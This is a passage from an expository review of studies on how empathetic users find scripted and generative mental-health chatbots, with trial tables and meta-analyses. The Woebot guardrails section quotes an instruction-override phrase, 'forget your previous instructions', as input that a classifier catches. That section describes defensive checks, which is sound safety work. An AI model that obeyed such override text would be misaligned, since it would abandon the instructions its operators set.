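| C. "That sounds hard. Was it something recent?" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.5 + 0.30 + 2.00 = 2.80 |

The program sends C. B is warmer and more fluent, but it contains the whole of an earlier message, so its distance from that message is 0. Its distance from "How are you feeling?" is 0.94, because the two share the word "you", so its average distance is 0.47. If novelty had a weight of 1 instead of 2, B would win by 2.07 to 1.80.

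The team chose the weights by trying different values. Giving novelty the most weight makes sense for a bot that people use regularly, because a sympathetic sentence is less convincing once the user recognises it as a stock phrase. Ye, Phang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Empathy*, report that another rule-based chatbot for the technique became repetitive and lost emotional resonance with longer use.

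However, the formula becomes much worse at preventing repetition as the conversation gets longer, because it averages over all the saved messages and a single exact repeat barely lowers the average. Suppose the bot has saved 50 messages, of which one is identical to B and the other 49 share no words with it. B's novelty is then 49/50 = 0.98, and its total of 3.56 easily beats C's. A designer who wants to reuse the formula could instead measure the distance from the most similar earlier message, which would give B a novelty of 0 however long the conversation had lasted.

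### The second survey

The team recruited 23 volunteers aged 22 to 70 who all already knew the technique. They agreed to use the bot four times in five days, and 16 returned a questionnaire. Two of the four conversations were with Kai, the main persona, which drew on the whole collection of messages. The other two were with personas that had a human-looking portrait, such as Olivia or Robert, and used only sentences by writers of a matching sex and age group.

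The table combines "agree" and "strongly agree".

| Statement | First bot | Rebuilt bot: Kai | Rebuilt bot: other personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot displayed empathy | 20% | 88% | 75% |
| The conversation was engaging | 30% | 69% | 69% |
| The platform was useful | 40% | 92% (one rating for the whole platform) | |

On whether Kai displayed empathy, 75% agreed, about 12% strongly agreed and the rest were neutral. Nobody disagreed that either kind of persona displayed empathy, but 6% disagreed that the conversation was engaging.

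Two of the 16 respondents answered "strongly agree" on engagement for the human-like personas, compared with one for Kai. Alazraki and colleagues describe this difference as significant.

Two mental health clinicians tried both versions. Neither found the first bot empathetic, and only one found the second empathetic. They disagreed about whether either version was engaging, but each found both versions useful. The clinician who agreed that the second bot displayed empathy still described it as rather stereotypical and sometimes mechanical, according to Alazraki.

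### Whether the redesign caused the improvement

The first survey was probably even smaller than the second. Its published percentages are all multiples of ten, which would fit ten respondents, though 20 or 30 are also possible. Alazraki's slightly earlier thesis gives different figures for the same bot, with 29% agreeing that it was empathetic and 42% disagreeing, which fits seven respondents. Three late answers could explain the changes in the empathy and engagement figures, but not the change in usefulness, because the number of people who chose "agree" would have to fall from three to two.

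If there were ten respondents, two of them found the first bot empathetic, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 51% (Wilson's method, which suits small samples). Fourteen of 16 found Kai empathetic, with an interval of 64% to 97%. If users had judged the two bots alike, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in a thousand comparisons. The seven volunteers who never returned the questionnaire don't change this result much. Even if all seven had found Kai unempathetic, 14 of the 23 (61%) would still have found it empathetic.

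The evidence that Kai was more engaging than the first bot is weaker. Three of 10 people found the first bot engaging, compared with 11 of 16 for Kai, and a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

The team reports that 75% of users agreed the platform was useful, 17% strongly agreed and 8% were neutral. The 17% and 8% are impossible with 16 answers but fit 12, so four people may have skipped the question. If those four did not find the platform useful, the share who did falls from 92% to 69%.

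The higher empathy rating is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but something other than the redesign could explain it. Different people judged the two bots, without random assignment. The second group may have been more generous raters. They had all learned the technique beforehand, and people who like a therapy may also like a tool that delivers it.

Even if the new version was better, the survey can't show which change helped, because users got a more accurate emotion detector, warmer wording, more variety and a choice of personas all at once. The bot also recommended more exercises. Users who found these helpful might have rated the bot higher overall, including for empathy.

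The persona ratings are a limited test of whether variety in messages matters. Kai could choose from about 95,000 messages and each of the others from about 4,000 to 5,000, yet the same users found them equally engaging. Kai did slightly better for empathy, by 14 people to 12. Having about 20 times as many messages made little visible difference in five days, but the personas also differed in other ways, and users might have noticed repetition more over several months.

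To separate these effects, a team could give all users the same flowchart and exercises but randomly assign each user to the old wording, the new wording, or the new wording with no variation.

### The Mandarin and Farsi coaches

*A Multilingual Virtual Guide for Self-Attachment Technique* (Law, Hu and colleagues, 2022) also reported a high rating for a bilingual bot tested with 42 people, most of them new to the technique. The team translated the English messages into Mandarin and used a language model to write more empathetic versions in advance. People read every new message before the bot could use it. This is another safe way to vary a script, and unlike recombination, it lets someone check each message as a whole.

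Law and colleagues compared two ways of training the rewriting model. Among users of the first, 85% found the bot highly empathetic and 85% found it engaging. Among users of the second, 86% found it highly empathetic and 93% found it engaging. Overall, 89% found the platform useful. These results make it less likely that the English bot owed its high rating entirely to people who already practised the technique. The sample sizes are unclear because the three trials reportedly had 13, 14 and 27 participants, which add up to 54, not 42.

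The Mandarin study also shows how unreliable it is to compare ratings from different groups. To make the bot faster, the team used a smaller emotion classifier, which was right on 85% of English test messages, compared with 95% for the 2021 classifier. Yet 89% of users agreed that the bot was good at guessing their emotions in English, compared with 63% in the earlier survey. Law and colleagues regard this as a success for the smaller model. But a less accurate classifier is unlikely to have improved users' opinions by itself, so the new group may have been easier to please or typed simpler messages. The groups in the first and second English surveys could have differed in the same way.

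In *From Words and Exercises to Wellness*, Elahimanesh, Salehi and colleagues (2023) tested a later Farsi version with 51 volunteers for ten days. It recognised 12 emotions and had a pool of 152,000 messages. Half the time it sent the stored message closest in meaning to the conversation so far, and otherwise it picked a suitable one at random.

Users gave it an average of 7.34 for empathy and 7.58 for engagement on a scale from 1 to 10. About a quarter of users gave low scores, from 1 to 5, on each question. Users rated its emotion recognition lowest, at an average of 6.78, even though the bot distinguished three times as many emotions as the English bot.

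The written comments suggest that the larger pool had not fixed the bot's rigidity. Eight people wanted to talk more freely. Four found the answers rigid, and one of these four complained of "predefined templates and patterns". Users of the Mandarin bot had also commented on its rigidity. A flowchart sets the bot's next question before the user has answered, however the question is worded.

The Farsi team considered using a large language model but judged such models unsuitable for mental health at the time because they could invent facts or produce harmful text.

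### Replacing the stored replies with a language model

By 2026, members of the same research group were using language models to write the replies. Ye and colleagues combined Google's Gemini with a spoken voice, a therapist avatar and an avatar of the user as a child. Sixteen people used the app for eight days and rated its empathy 59 out of 100 on average. Because the sample was so small, the confidence interval is wide, from about 48 to 71.

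The participants found many individual replies thoughtful, but said that the bot rarely asked follow-up questions or suggested what to do next, both of which a flowchart does automatically. The app also reused the 2021 emotion classifier to control the avatars' expressions, and users repeated an earlier complaint, this time about reactions they could see. One user's child avatar sometimes struck an intensely fearful pose that felt "weird and unexpected", and another user's avatars reacted to neutral messages.

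A larger trial asked how much structure a language model needs. Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Matters*, randomly assigned 66 Farsi speakers to one of three coaches for eight days. All three used GPT-4o:

- **The staged coach** moved through 12 stages based on the old flowchart, with a language model judging when the user had said enough to continue. It also kept a long-term memory of the user.
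- **The single-prompt coach** had the same instructions and exercises, but no enforced stages or long-term memory.
- **The plain model** knew nothing about the technique and had no therapeutic plan.

Users rated the staged coach significantly more natural, at 3.96 out of 5, than the single-prompt coach (3.04) or the plain model (3.21). Its messages were also shorter, at about 230 characters each, compared with an average of 635 for the plain model.

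The plain model was rated highest for empathy (3.90), followed by the staged coach (3.73) and the single-prompt coach (3.44). These differences were not statistically significant, and the choice of coach accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. The trial therefore doesn't establish that therapeutic structure makes a bot seem less empathetic, but it also gives no sign that more natural conversation helps.

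The scores also provide no evidence that GPT-4o raised the coach's empathy rating. When the ratings are converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the 2023 Farsi coach, which used stored replies, scored 70, and the three GPT-4o coaches scored 72, 68 and 61. However, different people answered different questions three years apart, and 71% of the 2026 participants were already very familiar with language models, which may have raised their expectations. No 2026 participants were assigned to the older coach, so the trial can't show whether they would have found it less empathetic.

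## Testing a scripted bot against a generative one

The self-attachment studies don't show which kind of bot users find more empathetic, because that takes an experiment in which comparable groups use the two kinds over the same period. Few researchers have run one. The largest of the three described here, by the makers of Woebot, found almost no difference in how users felt about the two versions.

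### Designing a fair comparison

A counselling service may want to know whether to replace its scripted bot with a generative one. If it tests its own plain script against a polished commercial app, users may prefer the app for its looks or its name. Both bots should therefore have the same name, personality, appearance and exercises. They should also take the same time to reply. A script can answer at once, but a language model may need several seconds, and users could interpret the delay as either thoughtfulness or a fault.

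How much the two bots should have in common depends on the research question. If both follow the same flowchart, the test isolates the effect of wording. But a flowchart prevents the generative bot from pursuing unexpected remarks, and that ability may be its main strength. To separate the effect of wording from the effect of steering the conversation, a study could compare three versions: the scripted bot, a bot that follows the same flowchart but generates its wording, and a generative bot that steers the conversation itself.

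Researchers should use a computer to randomize which bot each person gets, or the order in which each person tries them. They should describe every version to users as "a chatbot", and ask which kind users think they used only after users have rated its empathy. If 60% of users in each group guess "generative", their beliefs can't explain a difference in ratings between the groups. If most guesses are right, the result is harder to interpret. Some users may rate a bot lower because they think it is scripted, while others may think it is scripted because it misunderstood them.

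The number of users matters as much as these precautions. When each person tries one bot, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference d if the number of people per bot is roughly:

n = 16 / d²

A medium difference of 0.5 requires 64 people per bot, and a small one of 0.2 requires 400.

The main outcome, chosen in advance, should be the users' own rating of empathy. Researchers can then code the messages to confirm that the bots differed, as Li and colleagues did with their activity coach.

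Both bots should also be good examples of their kind, with a script by skilled writers for one and a current model for the other. Ideally, someone with no stake in either bot would run the test.

### Two versions of Woebot

Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) meet several of these conditions in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*. In October 2023 they recruited 160 US adults who had never used Woebot and randomly assigned them to use a scripted or a generative version of it for two weeks. They excluded people with a suicide plan or a recent suicide attempt.

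Both versions asked how the user felt. If the answer was negative, the bot asked about the problem, summed it up and checked the summary with the user. It then led the user through an exercise for challenging negative thoughts. Users in a good mood wrote down three things they were grateful for.

The scripted version was more sophisticated than ELIZA. It used language processing to choose from a list of replies, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry on MedPath. The generative version relied mainly on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022.

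| Measure | Scripted (79 people) | Generative (81 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem summaries that users confirmed | 178 of 258 (69%) | 286 of 292 (98%) |
| Working alliance bond after 3 days, out of 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Working alliance bond after 2 weeks, out of 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Satisfaction, from 8 to 32 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Sessions per person | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Active days per person | 9 | 10 |
| Exchanges per person | 342 | 267 |
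| Users who guessed their version correctly | 34% | 66% |

The generative version was clearly better at summing up users' problems. Campellone and colleagues describe this as responding "with empathy", but they measured only whether users agreed that the bot had understood, as judged by two team members who read the transcripts. In their published example, a user mentions a stressful day and feeling depressed. The bot replies that the stress seems to have left the user feeling down, and the user answers "pretty much".

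This measures understanding, not warmth or concern. It may favour generated text, because a close paraphrase of the user's words is hard to reject. Still, users made the judgement themselves, and a gap of 29 percentage points is too large to be chance.

The bond may have been no stronger because the scripted bot made few mistakes per user. It summed up 258 problems for 79 people in two weeks, or about three each, and got 80 wrong, which is about one mistake per person in more than 300 exchanges. Each mistake also came with a question that let the user correct it. An occasional misreading of this kind may do little harm to a relationship, although a user who met three in a row might feel differently.

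The trial may also have missed a real difference. Campellone and colleagues did not choose the sample size to detect one, and they report no significance tests. The 95% confidence interval for the final difference in bond, calculated from their published standard deviations, extends about 0.35 points in either direction. With about 80 people per version, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, or half a point on the bond scale. A large advantage for either version is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

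Users of the scripted version had two more sessions on average, with a confidence interval from about 0.1 to 3.9. They may have enjoyed it more, or needed more attempts to get help. Campellone and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and suggest that the generative version was more efficient. It isn't clear from the logs which explanation is right. The generative group came back on slightly more days, and sessions were about equally long in both groups, at 25 to 27 exchanges.

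If everyone had to choose one version or the other, about 66% of users in each group thought they had the generative version. The 34% figure therefore doesn't mean that users of the script were unusually bad at recognising it. Overall, half of the guesses were right, as expected by chance. The blinding therefore worked, and the similar scores can't be the result of users rewarding or punishing a technology they had recognised.

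Blinding might be harder with today's users. According to Woebot Health, more than half of the participants had never used ChatGPT. Someone who talks to a language model every day would probably notice sooner that a bot was choosing its replies from a list.

The trial also never asked users how empathetic they found the bot, and the bond score is only a rough substitute.

### How the guardrails narrowed the gap

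The generative version differed less from the script than its name suggests, because Woebot's designers surrounded the language model with checks, or guardrails. A typed message went through these steps:

1. A classifier looked for signs that the user intended to harm themselves or someone else. The system never passed such messages to the language model, and offered the user a list of helplines.
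2. A second model checked whether the message was on topic. If it was gibberish, an unrelated question or a command such as "forget your previous instructions", the bot steered the user back to the exercise.
3. The language model wrote a reply under fixed instructions. It was not to diagnose, give medical advice, answer off-topic questions or use offensive language, even when repeating the user's words.
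4. A filter supplied by Microsoft screened the text for hateful, sexual, violent or self-harm content.
5. Woebot's own software checked the format and looked for banned words before the user saw anything.

Before the trial, testers played 42 invented users and found no breach of the rules. Afterwards, staff read all 2,207 generated replies and again found none. The true rate of breaches could still be as high as about 1 in 740.

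A reply could also pass the rules and still be bad. When one user wrote only that they felt "hungover", the bot answered that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories". The reply contains no diagnosis, advice or offensive word, but it confidently guesses how the user feels, and that would be a very bad guess for someone with a drinking problem.

Each person received about 27 generated replies over 267 exchanges. The language model therefore wrote roughly a tenth of what users read if each exchange contained one message from the bot, or nearer a fifth if the team counted users' and the bot's messages separately. The rest must have come from Woebot's writers, as it did in the other version.

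The trial therefore compared a script with a largely similar script that contained some generated replies. The result is useful to a company considering that change, but it is weak evidence about a language model that writes every reply and decides where the conversation goes.

### The company's explanation, and what became of Woebot

The trial's 15 authors all worked for Woebot Health. An outside research firm recruited the participants and assigned them to groups, and the statistician did not know which group was which. But company employees judged whether the guardrails had held and counted the confirmed summaries. The company also had reasons to welcome a tie, which would suggest that the new technology was safe to add and that the existing product was not obsolete.

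Woebot Health published its own interpretation of the results before the journal article appeared. It suggests that the language model may have had too small a role, and that people may not yet be able to tell the two kinds of bot apart. The scripted version also checks its summary with the question "Am I hearing you correctly?" The company believes that this question in itself "demonstrates great empathy", so users can experience even an imperfect conversation as empathic.

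This is plausible because, in Barrett-Lennard's cycle, the speaker's response tells the listener whether they understood, and the question invites that response. Asking also signals that the bot might be wrong. If the job-seeker from the earlier sections wrote "I blew it", a scripted bot might ask whether the problem was feeling low and trouble at work. The job-seeker would at least have a chance to answer "not exactly".

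But both versions of Woebot asked users to confirm its summaries, so the trial can't isolate the effect of that question. Testing it would require a scripted bot that asks the question to a random half of users, skips it for the rest, and has both groups rate the bot's empathy.

Woebot continued to rely on human writers rather than a language model. A March 2024 editor's note on the company's account states that people still wrote all the text in the public product. In April 2025 the company announced that it would retire the app on 30 June (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025).

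The founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the closure on the cost and difficulty of meeting the requirements of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices (Aguilar, 2025, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*). She also said that AI is moving faster than the FDA can regulate it (STAT, 2025, *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*). The closure is therefore poor evidence that users had tired of scripts.

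### When a script beat a generative bot

Yao and colleagues got a very different result in 2023 with three bots for parents with depression or anxiety after a birth. They worked with Postpartum Support International, a charity whose volunteers answer text messages from these parents, and used 7,014 of its conversations to build the bots.

The simplest bot answered every message with a general expression of sympathy and an open question. The second, which Yao and colleagues call rule-based, was a hybrid of rules and trained classifiers. The classifiers detected 13 common concerns, such as money or breastfeeding, and two states of mind. The bot then sent a matching reply from a pool that the team had selected from the volunteers' messages. The third bot was GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, with further training on the charity's conversations.

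Fourteen volunteers and coordinators from the charity tried all three bots in random order, playing a parent seeking help. They rated each from 1 to 5.

| Question | Simple script | Rule-based with classifiers | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed adequate empathy | 3.43 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| Understood me well | 3.29 | 3.86 | 2.79 |
| Realistic and engaging | 3.57 | 4.21 | 3.71 |
| Would come back to it | 3.36 | 3.50 | 3.14 |

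The rule-based bot scored higher than the generative one on empathy and understanding, and both differences were statistically significant. The difference in empathy was large, at about 0.8 standard deviations. In their comments, raters praised the rule-based bot's detailed replies and preferred it overall.

One exchange helps explain why. A user describes constant worry about money, including a college fund for the baby. The rule-based bot names the financial problem and expresses sympathy. The generative bot greets the user with a placeholder where a name should be, says it is sorry, and asks what is going on, although the user has just explained.

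The training data caused much of this. More than half of the volunteers' sentences were about logistics, such as passing someone on to a local coordinator, so the first generative version learned to write mainly about logistics. When the team removed these sentences, too little text remained to train the original GPT-2 afresh, so they trained their existing version further on the filtered text. The final bot still offered to find resources and then provided none, which confused its raters.

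The test also favoured the rule-based bot in other ways. Its sympathetic lines came from the charity's volunteers, and the judges, who were from the same charity, may have recognised a style they had learned to value. The generative bot had learned from the same conversations, but only the rule-based bot had a team picking out the best lines.

The rule-based bot's classifiers raised many false alarms. When it identified lack of time as a user's concern, for example, it was right in only 9% of cases. If it detected six concerns in one message, it sent six sympathetic replies, and one rater complained that it expanded "TOO much". But it told users when it could not interpret a message and let them correct a wrong interpretation. It scored 4.15 for identifying the limits of its understanding, compared with 3.00 for the generative bot.

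The ranking does not apply to current models. GPT-2 Small failed because its replies often missed the point, and within months the Woebot trial used a language model whose summaries users confirmed 98% of the time. Yao and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT seemed to overcome their bot's main shortcomings, but they doubted that it would be consistently ethical and empathetic with vulnerable people.

One comparison within the table is more likely to hold up over time. The simple script and the generative bot had almost the same empathy score, although they work in completely different ways. The bot that scored higher responded to the particular concern. Its lead over the simple script in empathy was not statistically significant, and with 14 raters the result is only suggestive. If users reward specific replies, a current language model should have an advantage over most scripts, because it can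 respond specifically to concerns that no writer foresaw.

### A simulated child instead of a supporter

*Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025) reports a better-controlled comparison, but one in which the user supports the bot. The bot, Lilobot, plays a bullied child who contacts a helpline, so that new counsellors can practise.

In the rule-based version, a program matches the trainee's message to one of 38 intentions, such as asking about feelings. Rules then update what the child believes, for instance that the trainee can be trusted, and the bot picks one of four stored replies. If the message matches no intention, the bot states the child's current wish, such as wanting the trainee to call the school.

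The other version keeps the rules about beliefs and wishes but also uses Llama 3.2, a small language model from 2024. The model recognises the trainee's intention, writes a reply modelled on the four stored ones, and improvises when no intention matches.

Thirty-seven adults recruited online talked to each version for 15 minutes, in random order and through the same web page. The team slowed the scripted version so that both took 15 to 25 seconds to reply. Participants then rated each version from −3 to +3.

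| Measure | Rule-based | With language model |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Natural behaviour | −0.19 | 0.14 |
| Engagement | 1.84 | 2.01 |
| Attitude towards the virtual child | 0.13 | 0.86 |

The study found good evidence of a difference in human-like behaviour and attitude, but weak evidence of a difference in engagement and natural behaviour. When asked to choose, 26 of the 37 participants preferred the version with the language model.

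None of these questions measures whether users felt the bot empathized with them, which would be an odd thing to ask about a bot playing a distressed child. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about perceived empathy. They suggest that generated replies can make a character seem more human within a fixed structure, which might also raise its PETS score.

In another part of the study, four people rated individual replies without knowing where they came from. On a seven-point scale for coherence and fit, the generated replies averaged 6.30 and the human-written ones 6.28. Most ratings were close to the maximum, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed. But the language model's advantage may also come less from the quality of individual replies than from having a suitable one when the user types something unexpected, which is why it matters to test whole conversations.

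Ten participants complained that the scripted version was slow, and six said the same of the generative one, although both had the same delays. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a poor impression of the conversation can affect answers about something else, such as speed. Irritation or pleasure could affect empathy ratings in the same way.

### How the three comparisons measure up

| Requirement | Woebot | Postpartum bots | Simulated child |
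|---|---|---|---|
| Same task and persona | Yes | Same task, but different conversation flows | Yes |
| Random assignment | One version each | Random order | Random order |
| Check on users' beliefs | Yes, and guesses were at chance | None reported | None reported |
| Number of people | 160 | 14 | 37 |
| Users' rating of empathy | No | One question, to people playing users | No |
| Language model | text-davinci-003 | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 |
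| Independent of the bot's developers | No | No | No |

Of the three studies, only the postpartum one included questions about empathy, and it had by far the weakest model and the fewest participants. None used a model from 2025 or 2026. A larger language model might have done better even in the most recent study, where Al Owayyed and colleagues chose a lightweight one because of server limits.

Newer trials tend to compare generative bots with one another, as the 2026 trial of Farsi self-attachment coaches did. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* compares a structured generative app with ChatGPT and a control group. Depression and anxiety improved more with the structured app, but only as a descriptive trend. According to the paper, most earlier trials tested rule-based or retrieval bots, many omit the technical details, and systematic comparisons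 between types are still needed.

### Relief from depression is a separate outcome

How empathetic a bot seems doesn't show whether it improves symptoms, so claims that one type of bot "works better" need separate evidence of that. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, a meta-analysis published in December 2025, covers 15 studies that compared a chatbot with no treatment, a self-help book or human care. In this table, a positive Hedges' g means that symptoms improved more with the bot than with the comparison.

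| Symptom | Rule-based: g (95% interval), studies | Language model: g (95% interval), studies |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51), 8 | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55), 3 |
| Anxiety | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37), 8 | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76), 5 |

The effect of rule-based bots on depression is small. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen bot user would be better off than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 57% of the time. The bots had no significant advantage over a self-help book.

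The estimate for language models is higher but comes from only three studies. Their results were fairly similar, and the interval is wide largely because there are so few studies. With three studies, a 95% interval extends at least 4.3 standard errors on each side, instead of the usual value of about 2.

In the meta-analysis, only the scripted bots had an effect on depression distinguishable from zero, but their effect is not distinguishable from that of language models, so the results don't show that only scripts help. The scripted bots' effect is estimated to be 0.10 lower than that of language models, with an interval from 0.75 lower to 0.57 higher. The comparison is also indirect, since the bots came from different trials with different participants.

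*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* finds a similar pattern among adolescents and young adults. Retrieval bots had the strongest reliable effect on depression, and rule-based bots had a smaller one. Generative bots may have a large effect, but the estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combines all types and finds a benefit of 0.40 standard deviations for depression and practically none for anxiety.

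None of these figures measures how empathetic users found the bots. The meta-analysis of bot types argues that language models make users feel more warmth and so build a stronger therapeutic relationship, but it pooled only symptom scores, which can't confirm this. According to the company, symptoms in the Woebot trial fell in both groups, with no difference between them. The trial may have been too short to have much chance of finding a difference. In the meta-analysis, the effect of rule-based bots on depression was 0.04 in studies shorter than four weeks and 0.38 in those lasting four to eight weeks, although a separate analysis by number of days found no significant trend.

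Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, come closer to linking the two outcomes. They reviewed 11 randomised trials, excluding bots that were pure decision trees, and scored each bot for emotional responsiveness, meaning how well it adapted its empathetic replies. More responsive bots tended to have higher completion rates, but the link with symptoms was less consistent.

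Reviewers, not users, gave those scores, and bots that differ in responsiveness also differ in many other ways. Still, the pattern gives reason to expect empathy to affect whether people stay before it affects whether they recover. A trial of this idea should measure perceived empathy after the first conversation, record who leaves, and track symptoms for at least four to eight weeks.

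## Why users judge the same words differently

Besides the wording, users' ratings of a reply depend on who they think wrote it, how sincere the sympathy seems, how often they have seen something similar, what else is on the screen, and who the users are. If users rate a generative bot above a scripted one, the generative bot may have written better replies, but these other influences could also explain the difference. A fair comparison keeps them equal for both bots, or at least records them.

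### Who users think wrote the reply

Dolan (2026), in *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, describes an experiment by Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain that separates the wording of a text from its label. They gave 84 graduate students in clinical psychology six excerpts from therapy conversations. Three came from real sessions and three from a customised version of ChatGPT. The students rated the excerpts from 1 to 5 for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness in three rounds:

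- **No labels:** the AI excerpts scored higher on all three qualities.
- **Swapped labels:** the students preferred the excerpts they believed a human had written, which were really the AI's.
- **True labels:** the human excerpts scored higher on all three qualities.

The wording favoured the AI and the label "human" favoured the therapists. In the second round, the AI text had both the favoured wording and the "human" label. In the third, the therapists' text had the label, which had a larger effect than the AI text's wording.

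Dolan reports the direction of each shift but not its size, and six excerpts are a small sample of therapy. If the same students read the same excerpts in every round, as Dolan's account implies, they knew by the third round that someone had misled them in the second. Trainee therapists also have a personal reason to prefer human therapists.

The same researchers had tried a simpler design two years earlier. In *Revealing the source* (Jain, Pareek and Carlbring, 2024), 140 people rated mental health advice without knowing its source and scored ChatGPT above human professionals for authenticity, professionalism and practicality. Six months later, 111 of them rated the messages again with the sources disclosed. Ratings shifted towards the human replies only on authenticity, by 0.45 standard deviations. No group rated the messages a second time without disclosure, so the six-month gap could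 explain some of the shift. Ratings for practicality did not move, so people who learn that a machine wrote some advice may find it less genuine but still useful.

The experiment in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* had a stronger design because it combined each real source with each stated source. It first confirmed that readers found ChatGPT's answers to medical questions more empathetic than physicians' answers, with averages of 3.25 and 2.60 (d = 0.56). It then showed large effects of both the real source and the stated one, and these effects were additive. ChatGPT's answers scored higher under either label, the label "physician" raised the score of either text, and the highest ratings went to ChatGPT's answers when readers thought a physician had written them.

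The label affects people who receive a reply as well as outside readers. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises an experiment in which people rated how heard they felt after getting a reply from a person or an AI. People felt more heard when an AI had written the reply, and also when they believed a human had written it. When the labels were accurate, these two effects cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by the AI and the human.

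Studies disagree on whether the label affects perceived empathy more than the wording does, less, or about equally. There is better evidence that the label has some effect. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* reports that Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 participants and found that identical AI replies seemed more empathetic when attributed to humans.

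Part of the penalty seems to come from what people want in personal messages. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) analysed 990 evaluations of written messages. Disclosing that AI was involved generally made the writer seem less caring, trustworthy, competent and likeable, and the drop was largest for social and interpersonal writing. Readers complained of lost sincerity and too little effort, though those who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

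A related experiment by Shen, DiPaola and colleagues (2024), *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, measured how much empathy readers felt *towards* the narrator of a story, so its results are not evidence about how empathetic a bot seems. When readers knew that ChatGPT had written the story, their empathy was lower by 0.27 standard deviations for stories chosen from a stored collection and by 0.40 for stories written in response to the reader's own.

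Under the additive pattern, a label shifts every score by about the same amount. When comparing two bots, telling all users that they are talking to "a chatbot" should therefore lower both average scores without much changing the difference between them. However, these experiments compared the labels "human" and "AI". None tested whether users rate a reply lower because they think it comes from a script rather than a language model.

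### Guesses when there is no label

People form a belief about who wrote a reply even when they aren't told. Healio (2025) reports a study by Hatch and colleagues in which a panel read replies to 18 therapy scenarios. Panel members correctly identified 56.1% of the therapists' replies and 51.2% of ChatGPT's, only slightly better than chance. They rated ChatGPT's replies much higher on qualities such as empathy and connection (d = 1.63), yet they responded more positively to replies they attributed to a therapist. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed clinicians also guessed authorship at about chance level and favoured whatever they believed an expert had written.

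These links between readers' guesses about who wrote a reply and their ratings don't prove that the guess changed the rating, since a reader who likes a reply may conclude that a person wrote it. Only an experiment that assigns the labels can separate these explanations. Researchers can still use the guesses to check whether the blinding worked, as it did in the Woebot trial.

Blinding can also fail for some raters but not others. In *A quantitative comparison of AI and human therapists during simulated therapy*, raters with more experience of therapy could reliably tell which transcripts came from an AI therapist, and disliked that therapist, while less experienced raters could not tell. The AI therapists also used more words and took fewer turns, which may have helped raters identify them. A team that tests its bot on colleagues and then on the public could therefore get different results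 for reasons unrelated to the bot's empathy.

### Warmth that seems fake

Disclosure made ChatGPT's advice seem less authentic in the 2024 study, but a bot can seem less authentic even when everyone knows from the start that it is a bot. Seitz (2024) tested this in *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots*, using scripts to fully control the wording.

In the first of Seitz's three experiments, 355 people imagined having a chest pain that spread to their arms and described it to a health chatbot, mostly by pressing buttons. The bot asked about symptoms and listed possible causes, with muscle tension as the most likely. Seitz randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the bot. One was neutral, and each of the others added three or four lines of one kind: feeling with the user, feeling for the user, or offering help. In the second experiment, 345 people used the same bots with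 a name, Jan, and a photograph of a doctor. In the third, 361 people watched a video of almost the same chat between a patient and a human physician.

Participants rated the bot or physician on seven-point scales. For authenticity, they rated how much it seemed to fake its identity or change its behaviour to please the user. The table shows how each kind of line changed the ratings compared with the neutral version.

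| Kind of line | Example | Plain bot: warmth, authenticity | Bot named Jan: warmth, authenticity | Human physician: warmth, authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling with | "I can well understand your concerns." | +0.68, −1.02 | +0.50, −0.78 | +0.42, +0.12* |
| Feeling for | "I am sorry to hear that." | +0.71, −0.90 | +0.39, −0.75 | +0.54, −0.11* |
| Offering help | "I will give my best to help you." | +0.56, −0.54 | +0.46, −0.15* | +0.37, −0.06* |

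\* Not statistically significant.

Every kind of empathetic line made the bots seem warmer. But claiming to understand or to be sorry also made a bot seem markedly less authentic, while the same words didn't have that effect for the human physician. Offers of help reduced the bots' perceived authenticity less. Seitz's explanation is that people expect a machine to help but don't believe it can feel, so its claims to feel something sound false.

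People who found the plain bot warmer or more authentic also trusted it more. An extra point of warmth went with 0.36 points more trust, and an extra point of authenticity with 0.28. For the lines that express feeling with the user, the two routes to trust almost cancel out:

0.68 × 0.36 − 1.02 × 0.28 ≈ −0.04

This fits the overall result that trust did not differ significantly between the four versions. Seitz describes the loss of authenticity as suppressing the gain in trust from warmth, and on these figures it slightly outweighed that gain.

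The third experiment makes this explanation less certain. The human physician was rated warmer and no less authentic, so trust should have risen, but again it did not differ significantly between versions. Seitz varied the lines rather than warmth or authenticity directly, and people who like a bot may rate it highly on warmth, authenticity and trust. The figures of 0.36 and 0.28 may therefore overstate how much either quality affects trust. The effects of the lines on warmth and authenticity are better supported because they come from random assignment. The contrast between bots and humans is weaker evidence because each experiment used a different sample and participants in the third only watched.

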